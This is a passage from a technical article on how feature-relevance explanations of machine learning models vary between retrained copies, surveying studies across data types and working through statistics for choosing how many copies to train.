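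Real inputs are seldom interchangeable. Their rankings become unstable where they are both strongly correlated and similar in importance; correlation alone is not enough. Caraker and colleagues retrained boosted trees, models that add many small decision trees one after another, on measurements of breast tumors. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and two retrained models disagreed about their order 48% of the time (the flip rate). Mean area and mean concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order never changed. The title's claim about collinear features is therefore too broad for practical purposes.

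The quantitative results need much more than the Rashomon property. The full Lean development has 16 axioms. One makes an input's relevance proportional to how often the model uses it, and others specify how often boosted trees split on each input in a correlated group. Together they imply that the dominant input has 1/(1 − ρ²) times the relevance of the others, where ρ is the correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. When Caraker and colleagues counted the splits in trained models, the ratio at that correlation was 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They advise treating the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They have no formula for neural networks, but the theorem applies to these networks whenever training makes one input in a group dominant and chance decides which one.

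To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, again using boosted trees, and looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair had its order reversed by more than 10% of the models. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. Part of that difference comes from the criterion, since one unstable pair is enough and datasets with more inputs have more pairs.

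They regard 68% as a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also push a stable pair over the threshold. If 8% of all possible models reverse a pair, a sample of 20 will exceed the threshold about one time in five, and many datasets have dozens of pairs. The survey is evidence that unstable pairs are common, but not that they make up a large part of a typical ranking.

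Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on the tumor data. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 380 (87%) had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Most of this instability came from the networks rather than from the sampling in SHAP. But in their general setup, each seed also changed the split into training and test data. When they held the data fixed for the boosted trees, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%, so the result for networks probably includes some variation from the data too. Correlation between inputs cannot explain all of the instability, because about 69% of the pairs lie within correlated groups by their own grouping, and many unstable pairs therefore lie outside them.

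### How large the differences are

Images are a hard case, because neighboring pixels carry much of the same information. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of several networks on two collections of small photographs. For each image they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \bar R_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

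where the sums run over all pixels. The two-input example has a ratio of about 2. A ratio of 1 means that the spread is as large as the average relevance. The table gives the range of results for three network designs and both collections.

| Explainer | What it computes | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Change in the raw score per change in a pixel | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | Effects along a path from a reference image | 0.58–0.74 |
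| SmoothGrad | Average over slightly noisy versions of the image | 0.47–0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | Differences in activations from a reference image | 0.45–0.98 |
| LIME | A simple model of the outputs for altered images | 0.61–1.00 |
| SHAP | Average effect of adding a part of the image | 0.25–0.42 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | Coarse regions, from a layer inside the network | 0.61–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | Coarser regions, from the last such layer | 0.82–3.17 |

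For most explainers, the relevances in one copy contain more noise from training than signal common to all copies. Even the low ratios for SHAP are inflated, because the average of 30 maps of pure noise is not exactly zero. An explainer that produced only noise would still have a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18.

All the copies had similar accuracy, ranging from 87.4% to 89.1% in the main experiment, which used 30 copies of a network called ResNet18. Woerl and colleagues found no relationship between the ratio for an image and the quality of its prediction. They searched by hand for large differences and found individual copies whose maps barely overlapped with the average. Those images show that such cases occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

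The ratios compare how repeatable the explainers are, so a low ratio does not make SHAP a bad explainer. A method that returned the same map for every network would have an infinite ratio. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may respond more closely to the features a particular network uses, in which case it would also pick up more of the differences between copies. Grad-CAM is more stable partly because its maps are less detailed.

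#### Tables of data

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image collections, using different random starts. They used the gradient as the relevance and compared the five most relevant inputs. For the tabular data, they drew 24 networks and compared all 276 pairs. As a baseline, they compared different examples within one network.

| Dataset | Examples on which any two copies predicted different labels | Overlap of top five, different examples in one copy | Overlap of top five, same example in different copies |
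|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Adult income | 8.7% | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Warfarin doses | 9.8% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Fashion images | 6.1% | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The seizure data are the clearest example of copies that predict alike for different reasons. The networks were about 97.5% accurate and agreed on 94% of the examples. Yet the five most relevant inputs for two copies on the same example overlapped no more than those for one copy on two different examples.

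For Taiwanese credit, the baseline overlap between two different customers in the same network was 0.55, so much of the 0.76 overlap comes from inputs that are relevant for nearly everyone. With German credit, two copies shared little more than one of the top five inputs. That dataset has only 800 examples, and retraining without a single one of them reduced the overlap to 0.49.

Black and colleagues then combined 5 to 20 networks into ensembles and averaged their gradients. This roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on their main measures. Letting an ensemble abstain when the vote was close increased agreement further, especially for German credit, where ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% of the examples. The gain applies only to the averaged gradients, not to those of the individual copies.

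#### Medical data

Another way to compare two copies is to train a classifier to tell which of them an explanation came from. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed) defines consistency as 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, averaged over pairs of copies, where a is the classifier's accuracy. Consistency is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right.

They applied this to networks that detect fluid in the lungs on 77,483 chest X-rays. With SHAP the consistency was 0.33, which corresponds to identifying the right copy about 83% of the time. With Integrated Gradients it was 0.17. The differences between copies appeared both in the lungs and heart, where a doctor would look, and in the background. Voting ensembles of three networks scored 0.34, no better than single networks.

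In their abstract, Watson and colleagues contrast the 0.33 with 0.94 for support vector machines, classifiers whose training error has a single minimum. The 0.94 was measured on images of handwritten digits, not X-rays. Single neural networks had a consistency between 0 and 0.07 on the digits, so the gap is larger when both methods are compared on the same data.

The consistency measure detects systematic differences between copies but not their size, so it is a poor substitute for an error bar. If one copy always gave a certain pixel 0.001 more relevance than the other, and nothing else varied, a classifier could tell the two copies apart every time and the consistency would be 0.

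*Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) extended the test to six tasks with health records and other tabular data. The consistency was 0.02 for predicting deaths in intensive care, 0.12 for tumors, 0.22 and 0.34 for two genetic tasks, and 0.53 and 0.59 for two diabetes tasks. Relevances can therefore be unstable on tabular data, even with only a few dozen inputs.

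Watson and colleagues also trained ten networks together and penalized them if a classifier could tell their explanations apart. Consistency rose on every task, for example from 0.12 to 0.45 for tumors and from 0.59 to 0.94 for the diabetes classifier. But the accuracy of the diabetes classifier fell from 83.1% to 72.3%, a larger drop than the 10% they give as the maximum. The method also makes the networks unsuitable for estimating uncertainty, because the penalty reduces the spread of explanations whether or not the data favor one of them.

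#### Regions instead of pixels

Coarser summaries can be far more stable. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that recognizes blond hair was using signs of gender. They trained it on photographs in which nearly all the women and almost none of the men were blond. They also trained a reference network on more balanced data and a third network to recognize gender.

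Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, divides each image into a grid of blocks and averages the relevance within each block. It ranks the blocks and takes each block's median rank over all test images, which gives one profile per network. A strong correlation between the profiles of the hair and gender networks, after controlling for the reference network, suggests that the hair network uses signs of gender. When they retrained all three networks with several seeds, this correlation hardly changed.

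The correlation between profiles remained stable, not the relevance of any block. The profiles combine many pixels and many images, and they come from Grad-CAM at a late layer, the least noisy explainer in the experiments by Woerl and colleagues, so the result is compatible with noisy relevances for single pixels. It suggests that some conclusions about a network as a whole can still hold after retraining even when the explanation of one image changes.

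The variance identity shows why grouping pixels into blocks can help. If two pixels in a block substitute for each other, their relevances have a negative covariance, so much of the variation cancels in their sum. In the four-copy example, each input's relevance has a spread of 0.245, while their sum has a spread of zero. Grouping does not help if the substitute lies in a different block.

#### Language models

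Neighboring words often carry overlapping information too, as in "extremely poor". Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five different seeds to judge whether a film review was positive. They then ranked the words in test sentences by attention, the weight the model's layers gave each word when combining information. For 14.5% of neighboring pairs, the order flipped between copies more than 10% of the time, and tripling the training length did not change this. Across whole sentences, the rankings were very similar, with a mean correlation of 0.96.

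They also added random noise to the original model's attention weights, which made 88% of the pairs unstable and lowered the mean correlation to 0.64. They take this result to represent all the models that fit the data. That goes too far without evidence that the altered models still performed well, because strong enough noise would scramble any model's rankings.

Caraker and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because attention is not a relevance score. All five copies also started from the same pretrained model, and fine-tuning changed its weights only slightly. The 14.5% therefore excludes variation from pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. Measuring that variation would require models pretrained several times, such as the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias families.

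### What makes the spread large or small

Woerl and colleagues tested how a network's design affects the signal-to-noise ratio. They trained 20 copies of each of many small networks on images of clothing, with one to four layers and 4 to 128 filters (the pattern detectors in a layer). The ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, as one would expect if the network averages over many parallel paths. Adding layers lowered the ratio, but the largest drop came from nonlinear steps, such as setting negative activations to zero. The networks with the highest ratios were linear ones whose error has a single minimum, which agrees with the stability of support vector machines in the experiments by Watson and colleagues.

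The training method also matters. When Woerl and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the ratio for ResNet18 rose from 0.59 to 0.79. They consider the two values similar and conclude that the noise is not an artifact of fast training. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the ratio still rose by about a third, so error bars from one training method may not apply to another.

A penalty on large weights can remove some of the freedom. In the income example, the squares of 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 0.68, while those of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.50. A small penalty on the squares would therefore push every copy toward equal weights, and the spread would vanish. A penalty on the absolute values would not do this, because both pairs add up to 1. Under the penalty on squares the copies do end up alike, but they split the weight evenly because of the penalty, not because of anything in the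 data about which entry matters.

Copies are also more alike when they start from the same weights. The X-ray networks, the OSCAR networks and DistilBERT all began with pretrained weights, so their copies differed only in what happened afterward. This may be one reason the X-ray networks were more consistent than the networks trained on handwritten digits, although their task was harder. Woerl and colleagues measured the effect for ResNet18 by giving every copy the same initial weights and varying only the rest of the training. The average ratio of signal to spread rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the spread was still larger, and the copies still highlighted different parts of the same image.

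## What to vary between copies, and how many to train

An error bar from retraining measures the effect of whatever differed between the copies. If only the seed differed, it shows the effect of the random choices in training. If each copy also had different training data, it includes the effect of which examples were in the data. The jet study did not report which of the two it measured, so its error bars are harder to interpret.

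### Seeds, data and hyperparameters

| What differs between copies | Question the spread answers |
|---|---|
| Seed only | How much could the relevances change if the same person retrained on the same data? |
| Seed and training data | How much could they change with a new sample of the same size from the same source? |
| Seed and hyperparameters | How much could they change if someone else had made other reasonable design choices? |

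Varying only the seed, with the same data and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers), is enough for a claim about what networks learn from one fixed dataset. A lender who retrains every month on new records needs to know how much the explanations vary when the training data changes, and so does a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about borrowers in general.

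The usual way to imitate a new sample is the bootstrap, which draws n examples with replacement from the original n. Each copy then sees about 63% of the examples, some several times. *RoSHAP* (2026) uses the bootstrap to estimate the whole distribution of an input's relevance. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, the aggregated score is approximately normal in large samples, so a mean and a standard deviation describe it well. The test examples should be set aside before resampling; otherwise, the same example can end up in both the training and the test data.

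In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues instead gave each copy a random subset of the training data and a new random start. They trained small neural networks and boosted trees on data about census incomes, criminal reoffending and breast tumors. The size of the subsets affected the estimated variance more than the number of copies did. In the census data, the variance for most inputs stabilized once each copy received about half of the training examples, and once there were 50 to 60 copies.

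The variance between copies trained on random subsets depends on the subset size. For a quantity that behaves like an average over the training examples, the variance between random subsets of size k is n/k − 1 times the variance between completely new samples of size n, where n is the size of the full training set. With half of the data this factor is 1, so the subsets give the right variance. With 20% of the data it is 4, which doubles the standard deviation, and with 90% it is 0.11, which cuts the standard deviation to a third. Relevances are not simple averages, so this is only a guide. But a variance that levels off as the subsets grow is not necessarily approaching the right value, because larger subsets also overlap more.

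Shaikhina and colleagues also compared ordinary test cases with those on which the copies' predictions disagreed unusually strongly. For neural networks explained with Integrated Gradients, the variance of the relevances was 20 in the first group and 46 in the second. With SmoothGrad it was about 20 in both. Depending on the explainer, one average error bar for a whole dataset can therefore be much too small for unusual cases.

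Changing the data as well as the seed adds more variance on some problems than on others. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) combined each of seven data seeds with each of seven model seeds, using boosted trees with strongly correlated inputs. When the procedure kept only the best model, the model seed accounted for 40.6% of the variance in relevances and the data seed for 37.6%, with the rest coming from interactions and noise. When independently trained models were averaged, the remaining variance came mainly from the data, as one would expect, because training more copies on one dataset does not make that dataset more representative.

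A smaller design can also separate the two sources. Suppose someone resamples the loan data three times and trains two copies on each version. The relevances of income are 0.30 and 0.36 for the first version, 0.41 and 0.45 for the second, and 0.35 and 0.35 for the third. The variances within the versions are 0.0018, 0.0008 and 0. Their average is 0.00087, so the spread due to the seed is about 0.029. The means of the versions are 0.33, 0.43 and 0.35, with a variance of 0.0028. Because each mean averages two copies, this variance includes half of the seed variance. Subtracting that half leaves 0.0024, or a spread of 0.049 due to the data. The relevance of income in a new copy trained on new data would have a spread of √(0.00087 + 0.0024) ≈ 0.057.

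Hyperparameters are harder to treat this way because they have no natural distribution to sample from. The spread depends on the range of settings chosen, and it is meaningful only if all of them give similarly good predictions. For example, in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), the grid of settings determined which genes appeared in the explanation.

Repeating the whole hyperparameter search for every copy would be the most complete approach, but it would also take the most computation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for accuracy rather than relevance in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They found that a procedure using 51 times less computation came closer to the ideal one when it varied more of the other sources of randomness. If the same holds for relevances, it makes sense to tune the hyperparameters once and then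 vary the seed and the data together, unless the question is specifically about one of them.

### Variation from the explainer

When SHAP relies on sampling, the spread between copies also includes the explainer's own noise. Hwang and colleagues compared this noise with the effect of retraining by using two seeds, one for training and model selection and the other for choosing SHAP's background examples. They ran five training seeds with the explainer's seed fixed, and five explainer seeds with the trained model fixed. Within each set of five runs, they compared the explanations for every person in the test data across all ten pairs of runs.

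They did this for five kinds of model, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. The last column of the table shows how often two SHAP runs with 100 random background examples on the same trained FT-Transformer had different inputs in the top three.

| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | Source that usually caused more disagreement | Pairs of SHAP runs with different top three |
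|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 988 | 16 | Training | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Training | 30% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |

Training mattered more for the two small datasets, although some models were exceptions. This is plausible because a few hundred examples constrain a network less than tens of thousands do. For the large datasets, the trained models were more alike, and the noise from using only 100 background examples was more noticeable.

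In Give Me Some Credit, a set of credit records, even the most relevant input differed in 43% of the pairs, compared with only 4% for German credit and 6% for diabetes. The German applicant whose two lists had nothing in common was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three inputs appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

To judge whether such disagreement is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with two randomized baselines. The first divides a total relevance of 0.4 among the inputs at random, with most of it going to a leading group, and measures the distance between two such divisions. The root-mean-square distance is

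$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-q)}{\kappa+1}}$$

where T is the total relevance and q is the sum of the squares of the inputs' average shares. A larger κ makes the divisions more alike. If three of ten inputs share 70% of the relevance equally and the other seven share the rest, q is 0.18, and κ = 10 gives a distance of about 0.15. The second baseline takes one ranking and scrambles it twice, with each additional pair out of order making a result less likely. It then compares the two scrambled rankings.

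Almost no pairs of SHAP runs exceeded the first baseline, even where the top three inputs often differed. Small changes can reorder inputs of similar relevance, so a small distance between runs does not imply a stable ranking. For the top three, the second baseline's threshold is lower than the smallest possible difference between two lists, so exceeding it means only that the lists were not the same. Hwang and colleagues also chose the parameters of both baselines to match the variation they observed, so the baselines are rough guides rather than statistical tests.

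Replacing SHAP's random background examples with the centers of 100 K-Means clusters removed most of the variation between explainer runs, but it also changed the explanations. Hwang and colleagues measured this against a reference explanation that used the full training data as the background. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, against 6% with random examples. Using cluster centers changes the background that SHAP compares the prediction with, so a small spread between explainer runs is not a reason to prefer K-Means.

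More background examples are a safer remedy. Going from 100 to 1,600 reduced the top-three disagreement for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. Another option is to run the explainer several times on each copy. With r runs per copy, the variance between the copies' average relevances is

$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{explainer}}^2}{r}$$

so the second term soon becomes small. Using the same background examples for every copy also removes much of the explainer's noise from the spread, but any error from an unrepresentative background then affects all the copies alike.

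The dual-seed design does not combine every training seed with every explainer seed, so it cannot show whether some trained models are harder to explain consistently than others. The explainer's seed also did not control all of the sampling inside SHAP, so not all of the variation comes from the background examples.

Running the explainer repeatedly on one model cannot replace retraining. Caraker and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between inputs. The order of correlated inputs flipped 18.7% of the time with single models, and 18.8% of the time when SHAP values for one model were averaged over resampled data. Averaging over 25 trained models reduced this to 3.7%.

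### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

The simplest shortcut is to leave dropout on after training. Each pass through the network then switches off a different random set of activations, so each pass can serve as a separate network. This requires no extra training and works on any finished model that has dropout layers. Schiller and colleagues chose dropout and a related method that switches off weights because training an ensemble took too much computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) describes several earlier combinations of such methods with explanation methods and tests more.

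The spread from dropout depends heavily on the dropout rate p, the probability of switching off an activation. Suppose dropout acts directly on an input with relevance R in a linear network. Programs usually multiply the surviving values by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same, so the relevance is either R/(1 − p) or 0, with a standard deviation of |R|√(p/(1 − p)). This is a third of |R| at a rate of 0.1 and equal to |R| at a rate of 0.5. The formula does not include the amount of training data, so more data would not narrow the error bar unless it changed R.

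Dropout also explores only networks close to the one that was trained. In the example with two identical income entries, the first copy gave x₁ a relevance of 0.8. Applying dropout to that copy would produce values that average 0.8, which would not reveal that other copies gave x₁ only 0.3. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes dropout as a coarse approximation that often underestimates the uncertainty due to limited knowledge. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compares dropout with two methods that treat uncertainty more rigorously and finds dropout's estimates unreliable. Both works concern predictions, but relevances are computed from the same altered networks, so the findings may apply to them too.

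A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. After one training run, a program can draw any number of sets of weights and explain each resulting network. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) did this with LRP to obtain a distribution of relevances for every pixel, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) used the same idea for a model of ocean dynamics. Sampling avoids applying the LRP formulas directly to weights that are distributions, which is difficult.

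Exact Bayesian training is impractical for most networks, and the common approximations concentrate around one minimum of the loss. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this makes them underestimate the uncertainty that comes from having many different solutions, and ensembles have consistently done better in benchmarks. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) did find several distinct groups of explanations among networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network, but these may not match the groups that retraining would produce.

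Checkpoints, which are versions of a network saved at different stages of one training run, also take almost no extra computation. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained networks five times on handwritten digits and five times on small photographs in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*. Within each run, they averaged the relevances over all epochs. For the digits, these averages agreed much better between runs than the relevances from the best epoch did. For the photographs, agreement improved only a little.

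Averaging over checkpoints can make the relevances more stable, but the variation between checkpoints doesn't estimate the spread between copies. All checkpoints in a run share the same starting weights and usually end up in the same minimum. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to a later stage of training language models, similarly warns that planning how many seeds to run requires the standard deviation of test scores between independent runs, not between steps of one run.

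Early checkpoints can also make the average worse. Gyawali and colleagues used relevances to select proteins that help identify Alzheimer's disease, with a method that limits the expected share of false selections to 20%. They selected 46 proteins using the single best model, but only 8 using the average over all epochs and settings, because that average included many poor models. They selected 60 using the average over 100 good models.

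Another approach combines the weights instead of the relevances. In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) trained a small input-scoring network ten times with different seeds, then averaged the weights into a single network. On artificial data, the individual networks sometimes put the three important inputs in the wrong order. When the procedure was repeated ten times, the averaged network ranked these three correctly every time. The method still requires all ten trainings, but only one network has to be stored and explained. It also produces only one set of relevances, with no spread.

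Averaging weights is risky in general because hidden neurons have no fixed order. The network used earlier to illustrate LRP had hidden neurons 2x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂, with output weights 1 and 2. Swapping the neurons along with their output weights gives a network that computes the same function. But averaging the weights of the two versions gives two neurons that both compute 2.5x₁, with output weights of 1.5. For the inputs 1 and 2, the output becomes 7.5 instead of 6, and the relevance of the second input changes from −2 to 0. Uçar and Hajiramezanali found that their method worked less well for deeper networks, and that its scores for individual examples were biased toward inputs that matter overall.

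In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. To get more variants from these networks, they added small random changes to each network's weights, or looked for paths between pairs of networks along which the error stayed low. They then averaged over the variants. They built many separate ensembles and checked how often two of them had the same top five inputs with the same signs.

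On a home loan dataset, single networks almost never agreed by this strict measure. Ordinary ensembles needed 12 networks each to agree about 40% of the time, while ensembles that combined both shortcuts needed only 2. On census income data, the number needed for 60% agreement fell from 20 to 4. Training the paths takes about as much computation as training their endpoints separately, so the smaller ensembles do save computation.

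These results concern the stability of the average. They do not show that the variants reproduce the spread between independent copies. With 100 variants of each of two networks, dividing s by √200 would give a standard error that is far too small. Changing the weights also smooths the function that the explainer describes. Ley and colleagues found that agreement could keep rising while accuracy fell, so they limited the loss of accuracy to one percentage point.

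### When a model is too costly to retrain

Some questions do not require copies. If a bank has to explain why its network refused an applicant, only that network's relevances matter, and the only noise to account for comes from the explainer. Copies become important when a claim goes beyond that network, for example to what the data contain or what next year's version will rely on.

For such claims, one option is the Laplace approximation, which starts from a finished network. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the weights could move without raising the loss much, then draws new weights from that range. This suits the jet study's diagnosis, since flat directions would get a wide range. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) points out that the difficulty is computing the matrix of curvatures. For a network with a million weights,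 this matrix has a trillion entries, so programs approximate it. Like dropout, the method stays near one minimum.

To check a substitute such as dropout or the Laplace approximation, one could train 20 copies of a smaller network on the same task and compare their spread with the spread the substitute gives for a single copy. The ratio could then serve as a rough correction for the large model. This correction could be inaccurate, because wider networks had less noisy relevances in the image experiments described earlier. Retraining only the last stage, such as fine-tuning, is another compromise, but it leaves out variation from the earlier stages.

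Even one additional copy is useful. If an input's relevance differs by D between two copies, D²/2 estimates its variance across copies. This estimate is very imprecise for one input, but averaging it over many inputs or examples shows whether differences of 5% or 50% are typical. The average still describes only one pair of networks, however many examples it includes.

### How precisely a few copies measure the spread

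The spread s is a poor estimate of the true standard deviation σ when there are few copies. If the copies' relevances follow a normal distribution, then (M − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of M − 1 squared independent standard normal values). For four copies, 95% of this distribution lies between 0.216 and 9.35, so the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.57s to 3.7s.

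The last two columns of the table come from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The mean of M copies lies within s of the true mean when a t value with M − 1 degrees of freedom is between −√M and √M. For one further copy to lie within s of the mean of the M copies, the limits are ±1/√(1 + 1/M), because both the new copy and the mean vary.

| Copies | 95% interval for the true spread | Mean ± s contains the true mean | Mean ± s contains the next copy |
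|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | 77% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.57s to 3.7s | 86% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | 91% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | 98.8% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.78s to 1.4s | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 50 | 0.84s to 1.2s | over 99.9% | 67% |

For the relevance of income in the four loan networks, s was 0.0455, so the true spread could be anywhere from 0.026 to 0.17. An error bar of ±s around the mean is fairly cautious for the true mean, which it has an 86% chance of containing, but it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of containing the next copy's value.

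With few copies, it is also hard to tell which of two inputs is more stable. If two inputs have the same true spread and vary independently, their values of s from four copies will differ by a factor of more than 3.9 in 5% of cases. This factor falls to 2.0 with ten copies and 1.5 with 25.

The relative error of s is roughly 1/√(2(M − 1)), which shrinks slowly as M grows. Getting it down to 10% takes 51 copies. This fits Shaikhina and colleagues' finding that their variances settled at 50 to 60 copies.

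All of this assumes a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong for inputs that substitute for each other. If half of all copies rely on x₁ and half on x₂, four copies will all fall into the same half one time in eight, and the spread will look small. If only one copy in ten behaves differently, the chance of missing this is 66% with four copies and 35% with ten, and it takes 29 copies to bring it below 5%. Plotting the individual values helps because the standard deviation alone doesn't show whether they form two tight groups or one broad one.

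### How many copies it takes to order two inputs

Often the aim is to find out which of two inputs has the higher average relevance. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of copies needed:

$$M=2.71\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here Δ is the true difference between the two average relevances, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two relevances across copies. The average difference over M copies has a standard deviation of σ/√M. If this average difference is normally distributed, the probability that it has the wrong sign is Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 5% when Δ√M/σ = 1.645, and squaring 1.645 gives 2.71.

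For example, suppose age has relevances of 0.30, 0.37, 0.34 and 0.31 in the four loan networks. Subtracting these from the relevances of income gives 0.01, −0.02, 0.08 and 0.05. These differences have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.044, so the formula gives 2.71 × (0.044/0.03)² ≈ 5.8, which rounds up to six copies.

σ should be calculated from the differences within each copy. With the two identical income entries, each relevance had a spread of 0.245, but their difference had a spread of 0.49 because one rises when the other falls. The true difference between these entries may well be zero, in which case training more copies will not establish their order.

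The 5% is the chance of getting the order wrong when the difference is exactly Δ, not the error rate of a significance test. With this many copies, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 38% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires replacing 2.71 with (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85, which raises the number of copies in the loan example from six to 17.

Close pairs can need far more copies. For the largest perimeter and largest area of cell nuclei in the tumor data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which gives roughly 120 copies. Caraker and colleagues consider this consistent with their tests, in which the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 copies but never with 50. The normal approximation predicts 23% for 25 copies, which is close to the observed rate, but it predicts 14% for 50. The mismatch at 50 is possibly because they had only 50 trained copies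 to draw from, so large sets shared most of their members.

### Experience from studies that count seeds

Researchers who compare the scores of learning methods have dealt with the same statistical problem for longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers ran one method ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test found a "significant" difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer explained how to choose the number of seeds based on the size of the difference one wants to detect, and warned that a test's error rates can be inaccurate when the data violate its assumptions.

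In *What Broke & Why*, scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes 16 seeds for each of the two methods, more than the usual handful. A gain of 3 points takes 44 seeds per method, and 2 points takes about 99. These numbers come from the same formula, with the factor 7.85 doubled because the two separately trained groups each add noise.

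*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimated that, in one noisy task, a test would have a 33% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. The original test with five seeds had detected no differences, while a test with 15 found clear ones. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trained every model three times and noted that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

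Training more copies does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared two kinds of agents on 64 test maps and concluded that some claims about new maps needed more maps, because no number of seeds could make them precise enough. The same applies to relevances averaged over examples. If the relevance of income has a standard deviation of 0.30 across applicants, an average over 100 applicants has a standard error of 0.03 as an estimate for all applicants, even if we train 1,000 copies.

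### Choosing the number from a pilot run

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation of the difference, and deciding on the smallest difference that would matter. Using this smallest difference for Δ is better than using the one observed in the pilot, which is uncertain. Because the formula squares Δ, a pilot that happens to show twice the true difference would lead to training only a quarter of the copies needed.

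The pilot's standard deviation is uncertain too. Multiplying it by 1.3 gives a value at least as large as the true one in 80% of pilots with ten copies. Suppose the standard deviation in such a pilot is 0.0455 for income and 0.044 for the difference between income and age, and that differences below 0.03 don't matter. After multiplying by 1.3, the numbers are as follows.

| Aim | Calculation | Copies |
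|---|---|---|
| Put income and age in the right order with 95% probability | 2.71 × (0.057/0.03)² | 10 |
| Detect the difference in a two-sided test with 80% probability | 7.85 × (0.057/0.03)² | 29 |
| Know the mean relevance of income with a standard error of 0.01 | (0.059/0.01)² | 35 |
| Know the spread itself to within about 10% | 1 + 1/(2 × 0.1²) | 51 |

The pilot copies count toward the total as long as the procedure does not change. If training ten copies is not feasible, five are enough for a first estimate, but the true spread could be nearly three times that estimate.

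Caraker and colleagues suggest adding copies in stages, starting with five models, going to ten if some pairs of inputs look unstable, and to 25 if the result is still borderline. From a survey of 37 datasets, they estimate that this takes about 12 models on average. But checking the result after each stage makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance, and they note that a rigorous version would need stricter thresholds. Their first screening step also works only for tree-based models. For neural networks, it is simpler to fix the final number after the pilot and train the remaining copies before looking at the results.

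## Combining the copies' relevances into one result

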